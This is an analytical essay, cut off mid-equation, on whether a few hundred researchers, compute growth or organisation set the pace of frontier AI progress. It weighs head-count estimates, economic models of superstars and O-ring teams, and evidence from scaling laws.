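# Whether a Few Hundred Researchers Determine the Pace of Frontier AI Progress

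## The claim, the head counts and how a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Many people who work or recruit for them believe that progress depends on very few researchers, by most accounts a few hundred. The belief has lasted through several generations of models. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) still described the developers as "hiring from the same small pool of researchers".

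The small-pool view is that a few hundred hard-to-replace people set the pace of frontier progress. The scale view is that growth in compute sets the pace and that competent teams are largely interchangeable. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. The large-pool view is that many thousands of people could do the work if they had compute and a place in a team.

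People talk past each other partly because "a few hundred researchers determine progress" combines three claims, about skill, replacement and pace, and each can be true without the others.

### What the claim would predict

The scarcity claim is that few people currently have the skill. If so, employers should find few candidates even when they search hard, the same people should be behind many of the successful models, and pay should rise far above pay in neighbouring occupations. Pay has risen that far. Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's offers to top researchers reached $20 million a year, while top engineers at large technology companies averaged $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity. The ratio is about 37 to 1. High pay is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because a company will bid up to whatever it gains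 by having a researcher its rival then lacks, and that gain can be enormous even if the field would have moved just as fast with the researcher at either company.

The replacement claim is that nobody else can quickly take over from these people. If it is true, a developer should stall after losing the people who ran its last training effort, and newcomers should need many years before anybody trusts them with the next one. Scarcity does not imply this, because a rare skill can still be quick to learn. David Luan, who led research and engineering teams at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and later ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) research lab, thinks this skill is both. Interviewed by Heath (2025) in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, he found it counterintuitive that so few people know what they are doing when some of the best started only three or four years earlier.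 But he said newcomers need to work beside people who have already absorbed the lessons of earlier training attempts. Progress may therefore be limited more by a shortage of good apprenticeships than by a shortage of gifted people.

Large employers can also protect themselves against losing researchers. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Wallstreetcn reprinted, quotes an employee of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who said that the company's model division keeps two teams of similar ability in core research areas so that one can take over if a competitor hires away the entire other team. That is one employee's boast, and the same division lost nearly 70 senior technical staff in a year. Still, a company would hardly pay for a second team if it thought the people in the first were irreplaceable.

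The pace claim is about how fast the best available model improves, which is separate from how companies rank against each other. If the claim is true, the frontier should slow when leading researchers lose months to job moves or to startups that ship nothing, and extra compute should help little without them. If a star's move lets one company overtake another while the best model keeps improving at its old rate, the star affected only rank. Most stories about hiring raids are about rank. The pace claim doesn't strictly need the replacement claim, because a shortage of researchers could hold the field back even if they were interchangeable, much as a shortage of electricians can delay a building. The full small-pool view needs both claims.

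### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers avoid repeating a calculation of that size, and much of the human work goes into getting it right beforehand.

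That work starts with experiments in which researchers train many small models that differ in a single design choice, compare them, and extrapolate the results to the size they intend to build. Some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, so somebody has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test, and skill at this is called research taste. When an idea works, the developer reaches the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. According to an estimate in 华尔街见闻, the compute for one complete experiment on a large base model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, which exceeds the pay of several researchers.

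Other staff prepare the training data. They collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. This takes engineers, as well as subject experts and contractors who write or grade examples. Models that act on a computer now need more than text. Luan told Heath that his lab built what it called gyms, simulated versions of accounting software, medical record systems or computer-aided design programs, in which a model attempts a task and gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

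Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The people in charge watch for hardware faults and sudden jumps in the error, and they decide whether to carry on, go back to an earlier state or change the settings. Few people have done this at full scale because few companies own the machines, and only a handful of people at each company get to lead a run. The shortage of experienced people is therefore partly a shortage of opportunities, and it isn't known whether people who haven't had the opportunity could do the job.

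Post-training then shapes the model's reasoning, tool use and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another. This is called distillation, and it can help a developer catch up faster. Evaluation teams test the model throughout for capability, reliability and safety. Luan compared the public tests to an exam whose content everyone knows in advance.

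All this depends on data centres, chips, networks, the software that splits one calculation across many machines, and the low-level code that makes each chip run fast. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) treats hardware work as a separate class of AI work from the "software side", its term for the researchers who work on data and models. Naveen Rao, then vice-president of AI at the data company Databricks, drew a similar distinction in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024). He said that scaling up a model takes infrastructure talent, and that the supply of such talent was growing while top researchers stayed scarce. But his own best example blurs that distinction: a former colleague, "arguably the best GPU programmer in the world", wrote code that every answer from an OpenAI model passes through. Rao exclaimed that this saved $4 billion, but did not show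 how he reached the figure.

Frontier developers seldom say how many people each stage takes, and the closest evidence is the contributor lists that some of them attach to technical reports. Insiders describe a small core with a wider ring around it. Luan told Heath that this is because a model is a single deliverable, whereas in ordinary software one person can build the save feature while another builds cloud storage. Choices in pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and speed work interfere with one another in ways that are hard to predict, so he thinks adding people makes things worse sooner than in most engineering. He would take ten of the best over a hundred of middling ability. The pay tiers in 华尔街见闻 have a similar shape: a few people on each model team at the top, 10 to 20 at each large company below them, dozens of star graduates, and then the much larger group of researchers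 who do the daily work. Thinking Machines Lab, a new laboratory started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had about 60 people in total in the spring of 2025, before it had a product, according to Reuters.

A training run's recipe is the full set of choices behind it, from the data mix to the order of the steps. Part of the recipe is written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which includes knowing which experiments failed. 华尔街见闻 compares the people who have it to chefs: when one changes restaurants, the dish spreads, no restaurant stays ahead for long, and the standard of cooking rises everywhere. If that is right, a departure that lowers a company's rank may well speed up the field.

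### Where the numbers come from

In March 2024 Rao told the Wall Street Journal that he thought there might be only a couple of hundred job candidates who had trained large language models from scratch or could help solve problems such as hallucination, the output of false statements as fact. His estimate appeared in *The Fight for AI Talent* (Bindley, 2024), in a passage that Slashdot reproduced. By early April Fortune (2024) was repeating it as a figure for the whole world. It was a recruiter's impression of his market, and it covered people with either of two rather different skills.

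Rao's interviewer suggested his higher figure. In December 2024, Alex Heath, who wrote a newsletter for The Verge, asked Rao whether he would put the number of researchers who can build a new frontier model under 1,000, and Rao answered "Yeah." Eight months later, Heath interviewed Luan, who said he would trust "sub-150" people with a giant compute budget and that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable contributors around them. Heath observed that this was still less than 1,000, and Luan said it probably was. Heath therefore proposed the 1,000 ceiling in both estimates.

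Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the outlier. In August 2025 he told CNBC that the huge pay offers reflected a hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas on the way to superintelligence (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). People often quote that remark, but he went on to say that the capable group is much bigger than people think and that some companies had simply gone after "a few shiny names".

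| Who estimated, and when | Reported by | Figure | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveen Rao, March 2024 | Slashdot, from the Wall Street Journal | a couple of hundred | People who have trained a language model from scratch or can help with problems such as hallucination |
| Naveen Rao, December 2024 | The Verge | under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model |
| Eight unnamed sources, May 2025 | Reuters | a few dozen to about 1,000 | An elite of individual contributors |
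| Sam Altman, August 2025 | Ma | tens or hundreds of thousands | People in the world capable of this kind of work |
| David Luan, August 2025 | Heath | under 150, plus about 500 | People he would trust with a giant compute budget, plus valuable contributors |
| "York", a recruiter, September 2026 | 华尔街见闻 | about 200, in China alone | People able to lead large-scale pretraining |

These counts cannot all describe one group, since fewer than 150 people worldwide cannot include 200 in China. According to another recruiter's pitch in 华尔街见闻, a candidate who stays at OpenAI is one of several hundred top researchers there, so that company alone would account for much of the global total. Different criteria explain most of the spread. Luan counts people who have the experience, while Altman counts people who could acquire it. They roughly agree on the underlying facts, since Luan also says that newcomers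 from physics or quantitative finance become useful very fast. The gap between 150 and 100,000 is mainly a question of how long a capable person on a good team needs to become one of the 150.

The speakers also had a stake in the question. Rao had sold his startup MosaicML to Databricks for $1.3 billion. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* describes how Amazon brought in Luan with several co-founders of his startup Adept. Both men had benefited from the belief that such teams are rare, and recruiters benefit when talent is scarce. Altman had reason to call star researchers replaceable while Meta was making his staff very large offers, and in late 2023 he had written admiringly of "10,000x" researchers. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give little weight to the exact figures.

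Accepting a low head count also doesn't commit anyone to the pace claim. In the interview where he accepted "under 1,000", Rao also said that Meta and xAI had caught up with earlier starters because improvement had "essentially stopped". Later models made that judgement out of date, but he evidently saw no conflict between a tiny talent pool and latecomers catching up.

Several other figures in circulation look like counts of the same group but measure other things. An industry source told The Verge that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers could afford to retire (*Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*), which is a count of wealth. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces how people moved between the leading companies and the startups that came out of them. Such a map shows the visible people and their connections, and omits anyone who could do the work but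 never got the chance. White House economists properly measured job listings that ask for AI skills, which rose 257 percent between 2015 and 2023, against 52 percent for all listings. But any listing that mentioned neural networks counts, so the figure is little help in measuring the top of the field.

A real count would need names and a fixed criterion, such as having made the final decisions on a pretraining run above some level of compute. The closest published figure comes from a list that ByteDance's recruiters drew up in 2024, when they began seriously pursuing core researchers. A ByteDance HR employee told 36Kr that the list had a few hundred names, but it covered only people the company wanted to hire.

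## The case that a few hundred people set the pace

People who hold the small-pool view disagree about the head count, but most of them argue that money can buy compute faster than it can buy the judgement to use compute well. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, recalled that a year earlier everyone had been talking about the size of their chip clusters. It argued that "large-scale clusters alone are insufficient" because the next advance would take breakthroughs, which talented people would have to find. A Chinese recruiter whom the outlet 36Kr calls Sam said in 华尔街见闻 that with the right people a company's compute and data aren't wasted, and that without them no amount of spending helps.

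Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a podcast in June 2026 that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers would be enough for a major advance, according to Çıtak (2026), in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*. Taken literally, his claim is about team size, and it could be true even if Meta had ten thousand suitable people to choose from. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) also treats elite researchers as the force behind better models, and calls the contest between American and Chinese models "essentially a proxy competition for talent", but doesn't put their number at a few hundred.

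Employers act as if a few hundred researchers set the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, nearly six times the median yearly pay that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives for chief executives of S&P companies.

### From costly experiments to a small group

Large experiments cost so much that even a rich developer can run only a few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's researchers have 200 ideas, 20 of which would improve the model, and a budget for 20 large experiments. If the developer chose at random, it would expect to find 2 of the good ideas. With a research lead whose choices are right half the time, it would find 10. Finding 10 at random would take 100 experiments, so the lead's judgement is worth as much as a fivefold increase in compute. On this argument, the same person becomes more valuable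 each time the developer buys more chips, because good judgement multiplies the effect of compute.

People who choose that well would not be scarce if anybody could learn to do it, so the small-pool view also holds that people learn it only by running large experiments. Somebody who has trained only small models has never seen a favourite idea fail at full size. 36Kr gives the example of ByteDance, where the head of the model division, Seed, had long experience of search, recommendation and advertising but had never built a large model. In 2025 ByteDance replaced him with Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models. 36Kr concluded from what followed that the job needs someone who has done it before. One change of manager is too little evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since ByteDance was also outbidding most of its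 rivals for researchers.

Developers let few people lead a large training run, so few get the practice. The scale of experience that employers want has also risen. In 2024, according to 36Kr, few people had trained a model on a thousand chips; Liu Yu had directed more than 4,000 chips at the Chinese company SenseTime, and so many investors pursued him when he founded a startup that he turned most of them away. Two years later, employers value experience with ten thousand chips. This could explain why the group stays small while the field grows, if each jump in scale makes earlier experience obsolete. If people who have handled a thousand chips can mostly manage ten thousand, the group should grow every year.

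### What a hire carries from one company to another

A researcher without exceptional talent can also be very valuable to a new employer, just by remembering what failed at the old one. Technical reports mostly leave out the settings that failed, which are the most expensive part of the recipe to rediscover. If a team has run twenty failed experiments at 50 million yuan each, a cost within the range that 36Kr reports, a rival that hires one of its members can avoid spending a billion yuan on the same failures. 36Kr compares this with the early semiconductor industry, in which companies could not fit all their manufacturing know-how into patents. It argues that in both industries the technology really belonged to a few dozen core people rather than to their companies.

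The main example is Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pretraining (training on images and video as well as text) at Alibaba and joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024. 36Kr credits him with rapidly improving ByteDance's multimodal models and laying the foundation for Seedance, its successful video generator, but cites no source for either claim. Another example is Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the developer Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model. He moved to Zhipu's competitor Moonshot AI in 2026 and is listed as an author on Moonshot's K3 technical report. An unnamed industry insider told 36Kr that his main contribution was post-training for coding agents, which had been Zhipu's speciality. The public author list can confirm that he worked on K3, but not whether he brought Zhipu's methods with him or whether Moonshot would have achieved the same results without him.

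An unnamed employee of another large Chinese company described a more aggressive tactic. The employee said the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to get all of them to leave. It would urge anyone who refused to join it to found a startup instead, and would help them find investors. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, the company expected to gain from its competitor's loss even if it hired none of the ten, which makes sense only if the competitor would struggle to replace them. This conflicts with the boast from inside ByteDance that a duplicate team could fill any gap.

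36Kr also reports, again without a source, that some candidates explain their current team's methods in job interviews. This weakens the case for scarce people, because a company that can learn a method from an interview doesn't need to hire the candidate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was talking about industrial espionage, and the remark supports the idea that a small piece of knowledge can be very valuable. But a secret that fits in a few lines isn't tacit knowledge, because a thief can take it without the researcher. In the same talk, Amodei attributed the improvement of AI systems to more computation and data with "relatively simple algorithms", which is closer to the scale view.

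The recipe argument is also much better at explaining how companies catch up than how the frontier advances. A new hire can bring only what another company has already learned. The field gains when this saves a second company from repeating the first one's failures, but somebody still has to make new discoveries.

### Two economic models of small differences

The best researchers may be only slightly better than the next group, but in two well-known economic models a slight advantage has large effects. The economist Sherwin Rosen set out one in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) to explain why a few performers in some occupations earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Customers don't accept quantity in place of quality, so several mediocre concerts don't make up for one excellent one. Recording and broadcasting also let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra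 cost. Under these conditions, the best performer can take most of the market with a small lead in talent.

A good researcher is worth more to a company with a larger compute budget, because a better training method takes the same effort to invent whether the company applies it to a thousand chips or a million. Suppose a company spends $C$ on compute, and its best candidate would make training more efficient by a fraction $g$ than the next-best candidate would. Hiring the better candidate gains the company roughly $g \times C$. If $g$ is 1 percent, the same hire is worth \$10 million on a budget of \$1 billion and \$100 million on a budget of \$10 billion.

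This explains extraordinary pay well, but it weakens the claim about pace. If the better candidate retires, the company hires the next-best one and loses 1 percent of its efficiency. In Rosen's model, stars can be very rich even if the field would progress almost as fast without them. For a few stars to set the pace, their small advantages would have to accumulate. They might, as long as rivals can't copy them, because researchers build each round of experiments on the results of the last. If two groups start level and one gains 10 percent on the other in every round, it will be 6.7 times as far along after twenty rounds, since $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$.

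Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) fits the work of a training team more closely. Kremer, also an economist, named his model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A project in the model consists of $n$ tasks, and worker $i$ performs one of them properly with probability $q_i$. If any single failure ruins the project, the chance of success is

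$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n .$$

If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the probability rises to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. A modest improvement in each person's reliability therefore raises the team's output by more than two thirds. If every attempt costs \$100 million, the average cost of a success falls from about \$287 million to \$167 million. A manager can't get the same result by adding more people of ordinary reliability, because they would not make the existing steps more likely to succeed.

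The model also explains why good people cluster. Raising one person's reliability from 90 to 95 percent adds about 1.9 percentage points to the success rate of a team whose other nine members are at 90 percent, but about 3.2 points when the other nine are at 95. The better team can therefore outbid the worse one for the same recruit, who also gets more done there. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's advances in mathematical reasoning, told Reuters that he had turned down a better-paid offer because OpenAI would put people as well as compute behind his work. The model fits group moves too. *AI人才争夺战内幕* (Goldman, 2025) reported that 19 current and former OpenAI employees joined Mira Murati when she started Thinking Machines.

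But the arithmetic gives little support to the idea that lone stars determine success. If one member of the 90 percent team improves to 95, the team's chance of success rises only from 35 to 37 percent. Even a member who never fails raises it only to 39. A weak member has a much larger effect. If someone with a 50 percent success rate joins nine people at 95, the team's chance is about 32 percent, lower than if all ten were at 90. If training a frontier model works like this, the engineer who keeps the machines running and the person who cleans the data matter as much as the famous researcher. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher, described hiring to Reuters in similar terms, saying that developers want complementary specialists and ask themselves whether they have enough rooks and knights.

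The figures also hold only if nobody can repeat a failed step. If the team notices each failure and gets one more independent try, a 90 percent step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the ten-step project succeeds about 90 percent of the time. With the same retry, the stronger team reaches about 98 percent. The compute for a second attempt therefore removes most of the difference between the teams. Small trial runs and saved checkpoints give developers many second chances, so the O-ring argument is strongest for decisions that are too expensive to repeat, such as the settings of a developer's largest pretraining run.

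### The premises that need evidence

Large experiments are expensive, but how much the best researchers' judgement multiplies compute is disputed, and until recently nobody had measured it. *TasteVal* (2026) notes that forecasters of AI research had relied on expert judgement to estimate research taste. The benchmark compares models with 24 human researchers on eight AI research tasks, using the same budgets. It separates experiment design from coding so that programming skill isn't mistaken for good judgement. With 40 hours of one chip's time, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human baseline. The models' score, expressed as a multiplier on compute, has doubled every three months since December 2025.

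This result would be surprising if good experimental design depended on a long apprenticeship with veterans. But the tasks are tiny. The test's budget is 40 chip-hours, while ten thousand chips running for thirty days use 7.2 million, or 180,000 times as much. *TasteVal* also gives participants a problem to work on, whereas a research lead has to decide which problem is worth working on.

Choosing which experiment to run looks harder than proposing worthwhile ones, at least for machines. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank follow-up experiments. Automated judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Yet Kanke could not show that running a model's top-ranked experiment was any better than running the first one it had listed. This is what we would expect if good selection is scarcer than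 good ideas, as the small-pool view holds. Kanke tested only models, so the result doesn't show how many humans can select well.

Testing the claim that only veterans of large runs can do the work requires evidence of how newcomers perform when a developer gives them the chance. Sébastien Bubeck, who moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, told Reuters that his team included exceptional mathematicians who would not have entered AI without its recent progress, and that they "make a difference". He didn't say how long they took to make a difference, or whether anyone had trusted them with a full-scale run.

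The hardest premise to test is that the whole field would have moved more slowly without these people. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are probably the best example in its favor. Amodei credited OpenAI with the first of them and said that Anthropic had since made innovations of its own. A very small group at OpenAI set the field's pace if others would have taken years to reach the same idea, but if others were a few months away, the group only changed which company was ahead.

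## The case for compute, organisation and a larger pool

Large experiments are expensive, and on the small-pool view this makes good judgement very valuable. Supporters of the scale view argue instead that the expense leaves the field short of compute, and that whoever has enough compute will find people to use it.

### What more compute buys

The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end. Researchers tend to plan a project as if their computers will never get faster, which makes building in what good players know the obvious way to improve a chess program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler program that searches more positions overtakes it. Massive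 search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and about 20 years later search combined with learning from self-play beat top players at Go. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

Sutton's lesson is about decades, though, while the small-pool view is mostly about the short term, when he grants that built-in knowledge always helps. Somebody also had to invent the general methods that won, and we can't tell from his history how many people could have done it.

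Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on what compute buys. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $C_c$ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the program splits text into tokens. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Those are poor returns, but they were steady over eight orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a bigger model would achieve before paying for it. Design seemed to matter much less. With the number of weights held fixed, Kaplan and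 colleagues could change the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

The small exponent also means that an idea that lowers the loss slightly can save a lot of compute. One of the oddly shaped models came within 3 percent of a standard model's loss, but by the same formula, closing that gap would take about 1.8 times the compute. If a researcher finds a way to lower the loss by 5 percent, the company would otherwise have needed 2.8 times the compute to match it. So the scaling law doesn't show that clever researchers matter little, unless their improvements are tiny or rivals find them just as quickly.

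The formula is also not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, in which $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and treats it as a local fit whose slope can differ between settings. The advice drawn from the first fits was also wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most new compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment with more than 400 models, which found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The researchers then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher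 on a wide range of tests.

That improvement came from an idea and needed no extra compute for the final run. But the researchers found it by training hundreds of models and fitting a curve, and any competent team could use it after they published it. This looks more like evidence that progress depends on well-equipped research groups than on irreplaceable individuals.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei holds a strong version of the scale view. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed the argument of his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had argued that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much, and that about seven things do: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and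 two things related to numerical stability. He said that reinforcement learning now improves with scale on a wide variety of tasks, just as pretraining did, although Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for it.

Most of the items on Amodei's list aren't compute, however. Choosing broad data, finding an objective that scales and keeping a huge calculation stable all require skilled people, and they are much of what frontier developers hire researchers to do. His hypothesis identifies which problems researchers should work on, but not how many people can solve them. Patel also mentioned that Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. If Sutton is right, the field is missing an idea, and more compute won't make up for it.

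A stronger argument for the scale view is that ideas depend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. On this account, a company with ten times the compute gets more ideas as well as bigger models. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the same companies probably also had the best researchers, because they could pay for them. Compute also attracts researchers. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that Meta could offer more compute per researcher, and that even very high pay was small compared with its spending on data centres. Where the same companies have both the talent and the compute, we can't tell from past breakthroughs which one produced them.

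According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman has suggested that the company with the most compute will win if the leading developers' models keep improving quickly and roughly in step. Models improve in step only if no company keeps an important idea to itself for long, and people who think a small pool of researchers determines progress would dispute that assumption.

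### Who gets the chance to prove it

Sam Altman makes the strongest claim for a large pool, estimating that there are tens or hundreds of thousands of capable people. Ma also quotes him as saying that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of them. The second number is presumably lower because untested talent is hard to recognise. Altman gave no evidence for either number, but the much lower estimates mostly count people with experience, and those counts would stay low however many capable people there were.

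Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight developers each let ten people make the main decisions on their largest training runs, and that each person keeps the position for two years. That makes 80 positions, which 200 people would hold over five years. That total would be the same whether 500 or 50,000 people in the world could do the work. Those who never held a position would have had no chance to prove that they could run large experiments.

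Employers have good reasons to keep choosing proven leads. If a training run costs \$200 million, and a proven lead succeeds 90 percent of the time and an able newcomer 85 percent, choosing the newcomer costs the company \$10 million on average. The company should be willing to pay the proven lead up to \$10 million more, even if a single run would teach the newcomer everything they lack. A company that does train the newcomer may then lose them to a competitor. Proven leads can therefore stay scarce and expensive for years, even if many others in the field could replace them.

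Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, gives a reason why the positions are so few in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. A developer does only a few big pretraining runs a year, he writes, and it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. Post-training is more open to outsiders. Ai2's Tülu 3 project, which had just over 20 authors, used between 100 and 600 chips at a time for four to five months and evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of its models. About 80 percent of its experiments used a small model and finished within a day. People can get a lot of practice from such short experiments, so the selection problem should be much less severe in post-training than in pretraining.

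A job at a frontier developer doesn't guarantee the chance either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less than that, through a budget the company reassessed every quarter. Its leaders included Ilya Sutskever, one of the most famous researchers in the field. The shortfall probably reflects OpenAI's priorities more than anyone's ability, but it kept the team from showing what it could have done with the promised compute.

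OpenAI has acted on the large-pool view to some extent. While Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as cultivating new talent instead of outbidding its rival. That plan would make little sense if newcomers could not learn the work. Still, the selection problem shows only that counts of proven people are a bad measure of the pool. The pool might still be small, since the counts would look the same either way.

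### Teams, tools and management

On the organisational view, a company's results depend on how its people work together and on the tools, data and management around them. Nathan Lambert said on a podcast in August 2026 that matching researchers' skills and getting the organisation chart right can have "multiples on the output of the model" (*Lessons from Nathan Lambert*). If he is right, a badly run company could hire the best people and still get less from them than a competitor gets from merely good ones.

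His explanation, like Luan's, starts from the fact that all the research has to end up in one model. The people closest to training learn first which changes work, and managers need to move staff and compute accordingly. But a director may insist that his own team's work goes into the model, or a leader may order a technical choice that experiments don't support. The company can then do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it. Interconnects cites Meta as a company that had wonderful talent and resources but still seemed to be looking for the right culture. Lambert also thinks the most useful work is often dull. He says that, after compute, the main bottleneck in a project like Tülu 3 is people willing to grind through experiments on data. Such patience may be rare, but it isn't the reason companies offer somebody \$100 million.

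Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar criticism of Zuckerberg. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg had hired "a lot of individuals rather than maybe creating a team". Benzinga (2025) reports that Suleyman had decided not to match such offers, so he had an interest in believing that they were a mistake. Zuckerberg seems to view the work similarly. Fortune (2025) reports that he compared Meta's new lab of about 50 people to a boat, in which anyone who doesn't pull their weight has a "huge negative effect". This comparison follows the O-ring model, which supports the case for a small pool of excellent people as well as the case for good management.

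Lambert still thinks individuals matter, and he credits the successful developers with extremely skilled technical leads who manage the complexity. On the organisational view, such people could determine a company's rank without determining the field's pace, because the frontier is whatever the best company has achieved and only one company needs to succeed for it to advance. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of making a certain advance this year. The chance that at least one of them makes it is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97 percent. If one developer falls apart after its leads quit, its own chance drops to zero, but the field's chance drops only to about 94 percent.

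The calculation depends on the chances being independent. If all five developers are waiting for an insight that only a handful of people could have, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and losing those people would delay everyone.

### Where the views disagree

These views differ from the small-pool view and from one another on four questions. For each question, the table lists a result that would count against each view.

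| Question | Against the small-pool view | Against the scale view | Against the large-pool view | Against the organisational view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much progress comes from ideas? | Compute explains nearly all of it, whoever runs the training | Most of it comes from new methods that took little compute to find | Most of it comes from ideas that only the same few people keep having | Companies with equal compute and equally good researchers do equally well, however they are managed |
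| Which skill is scarce? | Engineering that thousands of people already do well | A skill whose absence makes well-funded teams fail | A skill that able newcomers rarely acquire, even with compute and good mentors | Individual judgement that produces good models even in badly run companies |
| How quickly can others take over? | Newcomers replace departed leads within months | A company stalls for years although it keeps its compute | Only veterans from rival companies can fill the gap | A company stalls although its tools, data and management remain intact |
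| Does performance belong to the person or the organisation? | Stars do much worse after they move | Stars transform their new employer's results with no extra compute | Stars keep outperforming colleagues who have the same compute and support | Stars do just as well in any organisation |

Some of these results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. This may be weaker evidence against the small-pool view than it seems. If every company in such a comparison already employs some of the few hundred researchers, the comparison can't show what compute would achieve without them. A study that attributed a large share to ideas would be just as ambiguous, since the ideas might come from thousands of researchers.

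Job moves can also be misleading evidence. When a whole group changes employer together and does well, the result fits both the small-pool view and the organisational view, because the new employer has acquired both the stars and a working team.

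## How much progress comes from compute and how much from ideas

The best figure in support of the scale view comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. They used data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. One model may score higher than another because it had more compute, because it came out later, when better methods were widely known, or because its developer knew something that competitors didn't. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these three effects.

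### The regression and its results

They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted the equation

$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right)=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i ,$$

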